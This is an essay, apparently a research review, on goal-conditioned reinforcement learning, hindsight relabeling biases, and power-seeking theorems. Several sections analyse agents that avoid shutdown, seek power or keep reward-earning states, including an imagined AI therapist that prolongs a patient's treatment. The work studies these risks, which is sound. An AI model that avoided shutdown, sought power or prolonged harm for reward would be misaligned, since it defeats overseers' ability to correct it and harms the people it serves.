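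Changing the reward can redirect an agent only if the agent is capable enough. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms, a standard deep Q-network can't find its way out of the first room, so changing its reward won't get it any further. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and speculate that sufficiently advanced training would therefore tend to produce agents that seek power over the world, though they say their results don't prove this.

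A goal-conditioned policy is retargetable by design, because the commanded goal is the setting that redirects it. Suppose a robot faces two doors, one to a closet and one to a hall with four rooms, and its possible goals are the closet and the four rooms. Four of the five commands send it into the hall. But that count describes the set of commands. A robot told to go to the closet still goes there, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to hesitate.

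Turner has since added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about this line of work. He expects the post to harm readers' intuitions unless they already understand that reward is not the optimization target.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to connect the theorem to training. They assume that an agent learns one fixed goal, represented as a reward function, and that this goal is chosen at random from the training-compatible set. This set contains every reward function under which the agent's behavior in training was the best available. CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows why the set can be large. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" both belonged to the set. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored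 it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or go on to states it has never seen. Training has not determined the rewards for shutting down or for these states, so any rearrangement of those rewards is compatible with training. If shutting down is best under one arrangement, we can swap its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit. Continuing is then best, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. If the agent can revisit n of these states, avoiding shutdown is best under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training, or at least 80% for four states.

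The proof works only if the discount factor is high enough that the discounted number of visits to a revisited state is more than 1. For a state that the agent reaches on its third step and can then occupy indefinitely, this number is γ²/(1 − γ), which is 8.1 when γ = 0.9 but only 0.5 when γ = 0.5. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training. They call for work on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

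Goal-conditioned training is compatible with far fewer unintended goals, at least in familiar places. A robot that always headed for cell 3 would fail every command to go elsewhere, so its behavior would not fit the training rewards. But those rewards still do not determine what the robot does in places or with goals that training never covered, and the proof relies on that freedom.

Even there, the agent avoids shutdown only as a means to the goal it has learned, as Pac-Man does. These theorems support the premise that useful states accompany success under many goals, but an argument like Ngo and colleagues' still has to explain how an agent comes to value those states for their own sake.

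### Thorstad's objections and Tarsney's partial reply

The philosopher David Thorstad questions how much the theorems can support in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates three easily confused claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that agents would actually pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments about AI catastrophe depend on the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

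Thorstad mainly criticizes *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, and he thinks many of his points also apply to its successors. He argues that showing that an agent would avoid shutdown is the wrong goal, because shutdown avoidance would matter if the agent were already trying to disempower people, but it doesn't show that the agent would try.

He also proposes a way to defeat the counting argument. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as ones in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either this solves the problem, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states are much alike, in which case counting states tells us little about what the agent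 will do.

The first answer is more plausible than it sounds when the agent is goal-conditioned. If every state is an equally likely goal, adding a thousand sheep-counting states puts most of the agent's goals in Dreamland. That would change which states are well placed for reaching goals, and an agent that learned to prefer those states would not necessarily be seeking power in the ordinary sense.

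Thorstad also objects that if an agent learns its values from reasonable training, it may never have been close to having most of the rearranged reward functions. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he was never close to having the swapped values, so we learn nothing about him from the swap. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by counting only goals that fit the training, but they still assume that these goals are equally likely, which Thorstad would dispute.

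This objection is much weaker for goal-conditioned agents, because people change these agents' goals with every new command. But if most commands send a robot through the hall, a robot that keeps entering the hall is only following commands.

Thorstad also doubts that mistakes like the key collector's will persist in capable systems. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and never open the chests, and it answered that this would defeat the purpose of the game. A model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of how it behaves after reinforcement learning. A network trained only to reach physical positions may lack the general knowledge to make even that judgment.

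Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to an earlier version of the critique, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He drops the assumption that rewards are discounted and considers an agent with randomly drawn utilities that moves through a tree of choices and chance events. If one branch offers every probability distribution over outcomes that a second branch offers, and some more, the agent is strictly more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent can do nothing, as a destroyed agent would, but also has other options.

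The result covers few real choices, since most options close off some possibilities while opening others. A looser definition of power, which ignores which outcomes are on offer, gives a weaker result. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more options, but compared with going up, both only move probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. The agent therefore prefers going down exactly when it likes outcome 2 better than outcome 1, which is half the time.

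Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents seek power by default, but concludes that it may predict little, because an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. He expects the claim to predict better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. His theorems, too, are about power as a means to other goals.

### When the reward itself treats a means as an end

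*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes what happens when an agent receives reward for a means to an end. The paper is about misspecified reward functions, which reward something other than what people want, and is not about goal-conditioned networks.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is zero. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small chance ε of reaching the instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay, or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The best policy is always to move, and the worst is to reach the instrumental state and stay there, which gives an average reward of −1.

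Marklund and colleagues define the proxy reward, up to shifting and rescaling, as a mixture of true reward and value:

proxy = (1 − β) · r + β · V

Here r is the true reward, V is the state's value under the best policy, and β is the degree of confusion between them. The table uses M = 20 and ε = 1/15, with values measured relative to the common state.

| | Common state | Instrumental state | Terminal goal |
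|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Proxy with β = 0.15 | 0 | 1.7 | 19.8 |

The instrumental state has a high value because the terminal goal is one step away. Mixing in 15% of value raises the state's reward from −1 to 1.7. The terminal goal's reward is still far larger, but the agent can collect it only occasionally. The agent gets an average proxy reward of about 1.3 per step by going round the loop and 1.7 by staying in the instrumental state, so it stays. Its true average reward falls from about 1.1 to −1.

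With these numbers, the behavior flips at a β of about 13%. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, it flips at about 0.2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the best policy for the proxy is the worst one for the true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They also show how such a proxy could arise. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste or only want to be healthy. A common way to learn rewards from human choices assumes that people judge a sequence of events only by the rewards within it. If people also consider where the sequence leaves them, the method counts the later benefits they expect as immediate enjoyment. For comparisons between single steps, and with unlimited data, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. For longer sequences, it is a mixture of reward and value.

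An environment is sensitive to this error when its most rewarding states are hard to visit often and the agent can often visit other states that have high value but reward well below average. Both conditions held in *Montezuma's Revenge* for an agent trained on a learned reward. It had to cross a ladder to fetch a key, after which the game would end, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps coaching a patient through short periods without a compulsion, because each period earns reward and a cured patient would leave.

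Their account of shutdown differs from the usual one, in which an agent stays on because it has other things to achieve. If people want the agent to shut down, steps toward shutdown have high value. An agent that is mistakenly rewarded for the steps themselves may stay on to keep getting that reward.

The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be much more general, but they think their exact definition of confusion is too strict for real settings and leave a broader theorem to future work.

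### What a goal-conditioned network would need

A network that learns from a correct pseudo-reward doesn't start with this error, because its values are only predictions of reward.

The difference between predicting a reward and receiving it matters if a robot heading for cell 5 can wait. With γ = 0.9, waiting one step in cell 4 is worth 0.9 and entering cell 5 is worth 1, so a robot that chooses the higher value enters cell 5. If the robot were instead rewarded on every step with the value of its cell, waiting in cell 4 forever would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Entering cell 5 would still be worth 1 and would end the episode, so the robot would stay in cell 4.

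The environmental conditions are easy to meet in goal-conditioned training. Ending the episode at the goal prevents the agent from revisiting it, and a robot that is allowed to wait can stay in a useful but unrewarded state until the episode ends. Training would also need a process that turns predictions into reward the agent collects.

A person could supply that process by using the network's values as a reward. For it to arise without a person, training would have to make the network treat its stored average as a reward and continue to do so as its estimates for particular goals improved. Turner's account of habits allows for this, but neither the power-seeking theorems nor Marklund and colleagues' result shows that it happens.

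## Whether hindsight relabeling teaches control or mistakes luck for it

All three views assume that the agent's learned values reflect what it can bring about. If the values are wrong, the agent could maximize them without gaining any control, and the states it comes to prefer might not be useful. Hindsight relabeling can make this assumption false because the algorithm chooses the goal after seeing the outcome. In a world with chance events, unlike the corridor, the algorithm can store a lucky outcome as a success.

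### A gamble that looks like a skill

Suppose a robot stands in a hub with ten separate paths, each leading to a different room. Each path takes five steps and always gets the robot to its room. The robot can also press a button that moves it to one of the rooms at random and locks it there for the rest of the episode. Each room is equally likely to be the commanded goal, so the button puts the robot in the right room one time in ten.

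The robot presses the button while its goal is room 3, and lands in room 7. The relabeled copy of this step has room 7 as its goal, and so it counts as a complete success. Every relabeled press looks like this, because whichever room the robot lands in becomes the goal. If 80% of the updates use the landing room as the goal and 20% use the commanded one, the robot's estimate of the button's success rate settles at

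0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82

The button's true success rate is 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the sure path is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and relabeling doesn't distort that figure because the path involves no chance. The robot presses the button because its estimate for the button is 0.82, which is higher than 0.66. It then reaches its goal 10% of the time, when it could have reached it every time. More experience doesn't help, because the estimate converges to 0.82.

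The size of the error depends on how many relabeled copies of each step the algorithm stores.

| Relabeled copies per original step | Estimated value of the button | Choice (the path is worth 0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Path |
| 1 | 0.55 | Path |
| 2 | 0.70 | Button |
| 4 | 0.82 | Button |
| 8 | 0.90 | Button |

Four and eight copies worked best in the original robot-arm experiments. The overestimate grows as rooms are added. With 1,000 rooms, the button's true success rate drops to 0.001, but the estimate with four copies drops only to 0.80, so it barely reflects how little control the button gives.

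Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the distortion for the general case. Leaving out two details (the goal the agent was pursuing and the number of steps left), their result is

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

The left side is how often next state s′ appears among examples labeled with goal g, and P(s′ | s, a) is how often s′ actually follows action a in state s. The fraction divides the chance that relabeling will pick g once the agent is in s′ by the chance before it gets there. For room 7, that chance is 1/10 before the robot lands and 1 after it lands in the room, so the lucky landing appears ten times as often in the examples labeled with room 7 as it actually happens.

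Schramm and colleagues call this a survivorship bias. If a random accident can keep a robot from reaching a goal, relabeling assigns that goal only to episodes in which the accident didn't happen. They describe the result as a tendency to "run red lights", and the agent trained with relabeling ran the red light in their simulation of a car at a traffic light.

### When chance matters

The button is adapted from a construction in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021). To any world with finitely many states, the paper adds one action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Theorem 1 shows that any values on which Q-learning with relabeling can settle will overestimate the value of this action, for every goal and in every state where the agent isn't yet frozen. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action and visiting every state.

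An overestimate doesn't always change the agent's behavior. With one relabeled copy per step, the robot in the hub overrates the button more than fivefold and still takes the path.

Theorem 2 covers deterministic worlds in which the agent can reach any goal from any state. Relabeling introduces no bias in these worlds because the state and action determine the next state. Knowing which goal the algorithm later picked therefore adds no information about the next state, and the fraction in the formula above equals 1. Relabeling then only affects how often the agent practices each combination of state, action and goal. If the world also has finitely many states, learning can converge only to the correct values.

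Blier and Ollivier point out that many standard robotics simulations are deterministic, which helps explain why relabeling works so well in them. This bias therefore probably doesn't undermine the simulated robot-arm results described earlier.

Their own experiments used a space in which an agent leaving on one side reappears on the opposite side. Each action moves the agent a short way along one axis, and the environment adds a little random noise. In a four-dimensional version with the freezing jump, the agent trained with relabeling learned to jump every time and failed, while a universal value function trained without relabeling learned to reach its goals. In six dimensions without the jump, the agent without relabeling almost never saw a reward and learned nothing, while relabeling worked best of all the methods.

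The noise on ordinary moves didn't stop the relabeling agent from learning. Chance seems to do serious damage mainly when the agent can choose an action whose outcome is mostly luck. Freezing makes this worse, because the agent can't move on to other states that relabeling could have picked as goals instead.

### A pull away from control

A robot that walks to whichever of the ten rooms we name has a goal sensitivity of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and its final position carries 3.32 bits about its goal. A robot that presses the button whichever room we name has a goal sensitivity of 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and its final position carries no bits about its goal. Once locked in a room, it also has no options left, so training that should have increased its control has left it with none.

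This is consistent with the theorem that performance equals goal sensitivity plus a constant, because the theorem is about true performance and the robot is maximizing an estimate of it. So where chance matters, the view that learning to reach goals is learning to seek control holds only if the learning rule estimates success correctly.

If the agent gains only an ability, that ability is worse than its learned values indicate. The robot presses the button because it has a goal and has misjudged how to reach it, not because it has a preference that exists without a goal.

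The error also distorts the map of control, which is the average of the learned values over all goals. Suppose the button is in an alcove beside the hub. The robot estimates a value of 0.82 for every room from the alcove, compared with 0.66 from the hub. If it had to wait for its goal, as in the earlier example of goals that arrive late, it would wait by the button. And if useful states do become ends in themselves, the states that look most useful to this robot are those where outcomes depend most on luck. A researcher who saw the robot keep returning to the alcove might suspect a drive for control, even though the robot's choices make no difference there.

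### Reading intentions into outcomes

A more general account of relabeling shows why the algorithm can't tell luck from skill. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an agent's behavior to the reward it was probably pursuing. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, show that relabeling is a form of this inference. It asks for which task the recorded behavior would have been a good attempt. Their answer for an episode τ and a task ψ is

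q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) · exp( R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ) )

Here p(ψ) is how common the task is, R_ψ(τ) is the total reward the episode would have earned on it, and Z(ψ) corrects for how easy it is to earn reward on that task. Without the correction, relabeling would assign nearly every episode to a task that gives high reward for any behavior.

Ordinary goal relabeling follows from a reward of minus infinity for ending anywhere but the goal and zero otherwise. Under that reward, the only goal with any probability is the one the agent reached. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this reward is rarely the measure of success people care about. They extend relabeling to other kinds of tasks, such as running in a given direction.

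The formula has no term for how likely the outcome was, because the probabilities of the individual steps are the same for every task and cancel. The correction Z doesn't help in the hub because it is the same for all ten rooms. A blindfolded player whose dart hits the 7 gets the same label as one who aimed at it.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that relabeling with this formula never makes the data worse. This is compatible with Theorem 1 because the two results use different standards. The proof judges data by how close they are to an ideal collection of episodes. Under the goal-reaching reward, every episode in that collection ends at its goal, whether by luck or skill. Relabeling can therefore bring the data closer to this ideal and still make the values learned from them less accurate.

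### Copying relabeled successes

Some methods skip the value function. They relabel each episode with the outcome it reached and train the policy to copy the recorded actions, as if the episode were a demonstration. This is much easier to implement than Q-learning. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that the resulting policy can be suboptimal, perform worse than the initial behavior, or get worse with every round of training. Bigger networks and more data don't fix these problems.

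They explain the failure by splitting the method into two stages. The algorithm first pools what the agent did under all its different goals into one average behavior β(a | s). It then favors actions in proportion to how often they led to the goal:

π(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) · β(a | s)

The second stage is an improvement, but the pooling can undo it. Suppose the robot in the hub presses the button in 100 episodes and walks in another 100, ten times to each room. Ten of the presses land in room 7, so the examples labeled "room 7" contain ten presses and ten walks. A robot that copies them presses the button half the time. If it collects new experience this way, the proportions stay the same and it never improves. The button gets this much credit because every press counts as a success for whichever room it reaches, while each path leads to only one room.

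In this example, luck distorts imitation less than it distorts Q-learning with relabeling. The copying robot reaches its goal 55% of the time, compared with 10% for the robot that acts on its estimate of 0.82.

Eysenbach and colleagues found the same weakness in a small navigation task with two goals, one commanded nine times as often as the other. The copying agent learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, because most of the pooled behavior was trips to the common goal. To cancel the effect of pooling, they train a second policy that ignores the goal, and divide the first policy's action probabilities by the second's. In the hub, this would reduce the robot's use of the button from 50% to 9% after one round and to about 1% after two. The median improvement was 3% on a set of standard goal-reaching tasks, but 149% when the researchers skewed the agent's actions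 and 62% when they skewed the goals. They suspect that the standard tasks are accidentally easy for imitation because their data are close to uniform.

In *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, Zhang and Stadie (2022) compared the two approaches and found that Q-learning did better than copying on relabeled experience. Simply adding the two together hurt performance. Copying helped only when they limited it to actions that, according to the Q-function, brought the agent closer to its goal. This filter makes sense as long as the Q-function is right, but in the hub it would allow the button.

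Noise can hurt imitation too. Lei and colleagues added random errors to a simulated arm's movements in a pushing task, and these errors strongly affected methods that relied purely on copying their own successes. The researchers suggest that such methods implicitly assume a deterministic world and so become too optimistic. Their own method, which combines relabeling with a pull toward actions for other goals, held up best. But it doesn't separate luck from skill, and random movement errors are a milder challenge than a button that rewards gambling.

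### Corrections and their costs

The earliest proposed correction may address the wrong problem. Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, argue that relabeling is biased because it treats the agent's actions as those it would have taken while pursuing the achieved goal, which is often unlikely. They compensate by making rewards on relabeled steps larger than rewards on original ones. The agent learned faster in two simulated tasks, moving an arm to a point and flicking a spinner to a target position, and it learned more slowly when they made the original rewards larger instead. In some experiments, ordinary relabeling eventually caught up.

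The objection is strong against imitation, which treats the recorded action as the right one, but much weaker against Q-learning, which can learn from a step regardless of why the agent took it. By Theorem 2, there is also no bias to correct in a deterministic world. The faster learning may simply come from a stronger reward signal. Where chance matters, the adjustment makes the bias worse. If we double the relabeled rewards in the hub and halve the others, the button's estimated value becomes 1.61 and the path's 1.12 (assuming the same 80% share along the path), which raises the button's apparent advantage from 25% to 44%.

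Blier and Ollivier remove the bias by changing what the agent learns from each step. Their update has two parts:

1. It raises the estimate for the goal that the agent's current state satisfies, by a fixed amount. No luck is involved, because a state always satisfies its own goal.
2. It picks another goal at random, without looking at what happened, and passes value back from the next state in the usual way.

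In a continuous space, the chance of hitting an exact point is usually zero, so an agent rewarded only at that point would never receive the reward. Blier and Ollivier shrink the target to a point, scale up the reward to match, and calculate the reward's average contribution directly. They call this the limit of infinitely sparse rewards. The result is a density instead of a probability of success, but for any one goal it ranks actions in the same order.

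Unbiased updates make learning much harder. A randomly chosen goal usually has little to do with the agent's current state, so value spreads slowly and the updates are noisy. The network also has to represent values that are very large near the goal and tiny everywhere else. The method learned to move a simulated arm to a point but completely failed to learn to push a cube, which ordinary relabeling learns easily. In the space with joined sides, it failed above 15 dimensions, while relabeling still worked. An agent with unbiased updates can therefore end up with less control than one with biased updates if, in its world, the noise harms learning and the bias does not.

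Schramm and colleagues still use relabeling, but they reweight the examples. Their algorithm draws some substitute goals from the rest of the episode and others uniformly, and learns to predict how likely relabeling is to pick each goal. It then gives less weight to examples in which the outcome made the goal more likely to be picked. Suppose half of the substitute goals in the hub come from the landing room and half are random. The table tracks the examples labeled "room 7".

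| Where the button sent the robot | Share of examples | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 7 | 55% | 0.18 | 10% |
| Another room | 45% | 2 | 90% |

The weights restore the true success rate of 10%. Extreme weights make learning erratic, so Schramm and colleagues limited them and got the best performance by keeping them between about 0.77 and 1.3. In the hub, limits that tight would leave the estimate at about 0.42. This is still about four times the true rate, but it is below the path's 0.66, so the robot would walk.

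The method matched ordinary relabeling on three deterministic robot-arm tasks and did better on tasks where chance mattered. A simulated robot throwing a ball, with a 50% chance of wind, hit its target 75% of the time, compared with 55% under ordinary relabeling. A wheeled robot could take a short route that was sometimes blocked. With ordinary relabeling it drove into the obstacle repeatedly, but with the correction it hit the obstacle once and then went around. The gap was small on the physical robot, which succeeded six times in ten with the correction and four times in ten without it.

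The correction needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. It also assumes that the agent can see everything that affects what happens next. The throwing task violated this assumption because the wind was invisible and constant within each episode, but the method still performed best. Schramm and colleagues also criticize an earlier reweighting scheme, Bias-Corrected HER, for assuming that the next state doesn't depend on the relabeled goal, which is false in exactly the cases that need correcting.

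Hidden information causes a related error when an agent learns from someone else's recordings. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe a corridor beside a pool of lava, where gusts of wind can push a walker in. An expert who can feel the wind walks only when it is safe, so in the recordings walking forward almost always leads to the goal. A learner that can't feel the wind concludes that walking is safe at any time, because it credits the action with success that depended on the expert's knowledge of the wind.

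Huang and colleagues address this with a deliberately pessimistic model that predicts what would have happened if the learner had acted differently from the expert at the same moment. When the learner's action matches the expert's, the model follows the recordings. When the actions differ, the recordings don't show what would have happened, so the model leans toward bad outcomes taken from a separate set of failures. The agent then trains on episodes generated by this model instead of the recorded ones. Huang and colleagues prove that a value calculated from the worst case consistent with the data never exceeds the true value, although the trained model only approximates that worst case.

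| Task | Hazard on the short route | Success with standard contrastive learning | Success with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | Gusts toward the lava | 51% | 92% |
| Maze with a moving point | Three swamp cells, each active 30% of the time | 35% | 100% |
| Maze with a four-legged robot | Two rockfall zones, each active in 40% of episodes | 63% | 82% |

The 35% is close to 34% (0.7³), the chance that all three swamp cells are inactive as the agent crosses, so the standard agent was taking the shortcut every time and relying on luck.

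This correction requires someone to supply examples of failure, and the model's guesses are reasonable only if similar actions have similar results. The four-legged robot also needed extra recordings in which the researchers overrode the expert's decision to wait and let the rocks hit the robot. All the tests so far have been in mazes.

The corrected agent in the corridor takes a safe route of about 39 steps instead of a risky 13-step route that depends on the wind. It does this to reach a commanded goal, so its choice isn't evidence of a drive for control.

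## Reuse under a planner, a higher-level controller or a new task

In the examples so far, a person or a random draw supplied the goal. In larger systems, another program often breaks a long task into shorter goals and passes them to the goal-trained agent one at a time. The program selects these goals using the agent's estimates of what it can reach, so an error in those estimates can send the whole system to a state nobody chose.

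### One planning cycle

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, study agents that plan with a generator and an evaluator. The generator, usually a neural network trained to produce states, proposes targets for the agent to reach. The evaluator estimates whether the agent can reach each target and how long it would take.

Their main test world is a game on a 12-by-12 grid scattered with lava. The agent has to pick up a sword and a shield, in either order, and then reach a monster. It can't drop either item. The episode ends without a reward if the agent steps into lava or approaches the monster without both items.

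Suppose the agent has both items, but a wall of lava separates it from the monster. The only opening is at the far end of the wall. One cycle of a planner called Skipper then goes roughly as follows:

1. The generator proposes several targets. One shows the agent standing in the real opening. Another shows it standing in a nearby gap that doesn't exist.
2. The evaluator estimates the number of steps between the agent, each target and the monster. It puts the real opening 8 steps away, with 6 more to the monster. It puts the imaginary gap 2 steps away, with 3 more to the monster.
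3. The planner treats these estimates as a road map and looks for the best route. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the route through the opening is worth 0.9¹³, or 0.25, and the route through the gap appears to be worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66.
4. The goal-conditioned policy heads for the first target on the chosen route. The cycle starts again when the agent arrives or runs out of time.

For each stretch of road, Skipper estimates the discount the agent will have accumulated by the time it arrives, which is essentially a universal value function. The planner then scores a target by adding the reward collected on the way to the discounted value of the target state. This score is wrong for the imaginary gap because the agent will never reach that state. It will end up in front of the lava, or in it, and the planner should have used the value of that place instead.

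If the evaluator had correctly classified the gap as unreachable, its discount would have been zero and the planner would have chosen the real opening. Many well-known planning agents, including MuZero and Dreamer, have no such check and treat every state their models can generate as reachable.

### Why relabeling hides impossible targets

Zhao and colleagues sort targets into three types. For each type, the table shows an example target for an agent that has picked up the sword but not the shield, and the training examples that teach the evaluator about that type.

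| Type of target | Example | Where the evaluator can learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | The agent holds both items | States from the same episode |
| Never real | A picture of the grid with no agent in it | The generator's own proposals |
| Real, but no longer reachable | The agent holds only the shield | States from other episodes |

Hindsight relabeling covers reachable goals well. Under the "future" strategy, every relabeled goal is a state that the agent went on to reach, so the evaluator gets no relabeled examples of impossible goals. When the generator proposes an impossible goal, the evaluator has to extrapolate, and it may rate the goal as close because it looks close. More training of the same kind doesn't help, because it still produces no relabeled examples of impossible goals.

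Drawing goals from the whole episode helps a little, because the evaluator then learns that an agent with the sword can't return to having nothing. But no single episode contains both "sword only" and "shield only", so the evaluator never learns that the agent can't get from one to the other.

Zhao and colleagues add two kinds of relabeled goal. One comes from other episodes of the same task, much like the "random" strategy that did worst in the original robot-arm experiments. The other comes from the generator, so that the evaluator is trained on the same targets it will judge during planning. In their standard mixture, half of the goals come from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator. Same-episode goals get the largest share because the agent relies most on nearby reachable targets.

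The evaluator learns the number of steps D from state s to target g with a rule close to Kaelbling's DG-learning:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D is zero once the agent reaches the target, and infinite if the episode ends before it does. D is never zero for an impossible target, so each update raises the estimate. The network outputs a probability for each number of steps up to 16, so the same evaluator can estimate whether the agent can reach the target in one step or in ten.

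If a target covers several states, the evaluator should reject it only if all of them are unreachable. Zhao and colleagues prove that adding impossible states to a target doesn't change the agent's chance of reaching it.

### What rejecting targets achieved

In the sword-and-shield game, about 3% of the generator's proposals were states that don't exist, and about 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach. Even these small shares can mislead a planner, because it searches for the shortest route and an imaginary shortcut can look shorter than every real route. If bad proposals occur independently at a combined rate of 8%, a batch of ten has a 57% chance of containing at least one.

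The researchers trained Skipper on 50 layouts for 1.5 million steps and tested it on new layouts, some with more lava. They repeated the experiment 20 times. With the added evaluator, Skipper estimated distances to impossible targets much more accurately, chose such targets less often, and succeeded more often on the new layouts.

LEAP, another planner, is more fragile because it commits to a chain of targets, and one impossible target ruins the plan. On the 12-by-12 grid it failed so often that the researchers moved it to an 8-by-8 grid, where the evaluator helped. The improvement was larger in a simpler game where the agent starts with both items. Dyna, which updates its values using imagined steps, did significantly better when it ignored any imagined next state that had less than a 5% chance of being one step away.

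The best mixture of goals depended on the game and the planner. In the sword-and-shield game, where items put some states out of reach, Skipper gained most from goals taken from other episodes. In the simpler game, where that can't happen, it gained most from goals proposed by the generator. The generator needed different training, because it proposed more targets that the agent could no longer reach when it was trained on whole episodes instead of only later states.

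In these experiments, agents repeatedly pursued goals they couldn't reach, which is the setup for one of the working tests for a control drive. The researchers counted how often the agents chose such goals but didn't report whether the agents drifted toward well-connected parts of the grid while pursuing them, which anyone with the recorded episodes could check.

### Reachable but unwanted goals

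Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the name "goal misgeneralization" to cases like the key collector, where an agent skillfully pursues a goal that people didn't intend. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes the work on rejected targets, describes it as a form of delusional planning. The method wasn't designed for this problem, but Zhao argues that it reduces goal misgeneralization because the planner is less likely to favor a bad target. It should also reduce failures of ability, since judging a target requires the agent to know what it can do in unfamiliar places.

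This is true only of bad targets that are also unreachable. The key collector could reach every surplus key, and the agent in CoinRun could reach the end of the level. An evaluator of this kind would accept both goals, as well as a purposeless trip to a junction, because it estimates whether the agent can reach a place, not whether anyone wants it there.

### Subgoals that ignore the main reward

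Pursuing even a reachable and sensible target can hurt performance on the main task if the agent ignores that task's rewards and penalties along the way. The standard pseudo-reward has this flaw because it credits the agent only for reaching the target.

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Between the start and the hallway is a field of cells where each step gives a reward of -1. The hallway is an obvious subgoal because every route passes through it. But an agent trained only to reach the hallway quickly walks straight through the field, even though the best route goes around it.

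They propose that the agent should instead maximize

main-task rewards on the way + γ^(K−1) · (value of the final state + bonus)

where K is the number of steps taken and the bonus applies if the agent stops in the hallway. An agent trained on this goes around the field. It can also skip the hallway when that makes sense. If it starts in the second room close to the goal, it goes to the goal.

Whether the agent takes a shortcut through the field depends on the size of the bonus. With γ = 0.99, delaying a bonus of 1 by one step reduces the agent's return by about 0.01, far less than the penalty for a step through the field. Delaying a bonus of 100 by one step reduces it by about 1, as much as that penalty, so a shortcut can increase the return despite the penalties. In the experiment, an agent with a bonus of 100 took the shortest path, and the behavior of one with a bonus of 10 was between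 those of the agents with bonuses of 1 and 100.

The researchers then gave each learned skill to a planner as an extra move, alongside single steps up, down, left and right. The planner found the best route much faster with the skill that took the reward into account. With the shortest-path skill, it was slower than with single steps alone, perhaps because it had to keep considering a move that was rarely useful. It still found the best route eventually, because it could ignore the shortest-path skill. A controller that can only issue goals can't ignore the skill, so its agent would have to walk through the field.

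A larger test used four rooms, where each step went in the intended direction two times out of three. Planning was again fastest with reward-respecting skills, followed by shortest-path skills and then skills derived from the shape of the rooms. It was slowest with skills from option-critic, a method that trains on the main reward alone. This suggests that the main reward isn't enough by itself, although Sutton and colleagues found signs that the option-critic skills were poorly learned in much of the grid. Planning with single steps ended slightly ahead of planning with any of these skills, but the difference may not be meaningful.

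The hallway is the kind of well-connected state that an agent with a control drive would seek. With a bonus of 100, the agent gives up real reward to get there, so while using that skill it behaves as if it valued the hallway for its own sake. This preference comes from the bonus the designers set, and the planner can still choose not to use the skill.

### When goals are descriptions

A higher-level controller can also be a person or a language model that gives instructions in words. The goal is then a description, and the agent has to work out which states satisfy it. A current example is the robots that Xu and colleagues trained with relabeled instructions.

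Learning from Hindsight builds on GRPO, an algorithm that compares a group of attempts at the same instruction and strengthens whatever the better attempts did. If every attempt fails, GRPO has nothing to compare and discards the group. Learning from Hindsight relabels one failed attempt with a new instruction, then scores the whole group on that instruction. This raised the share of usable groups from 20–40% to 70–80%. On a set of simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions, the robot matched GRPO's final performance after 6 rounds of training instead of about 30.

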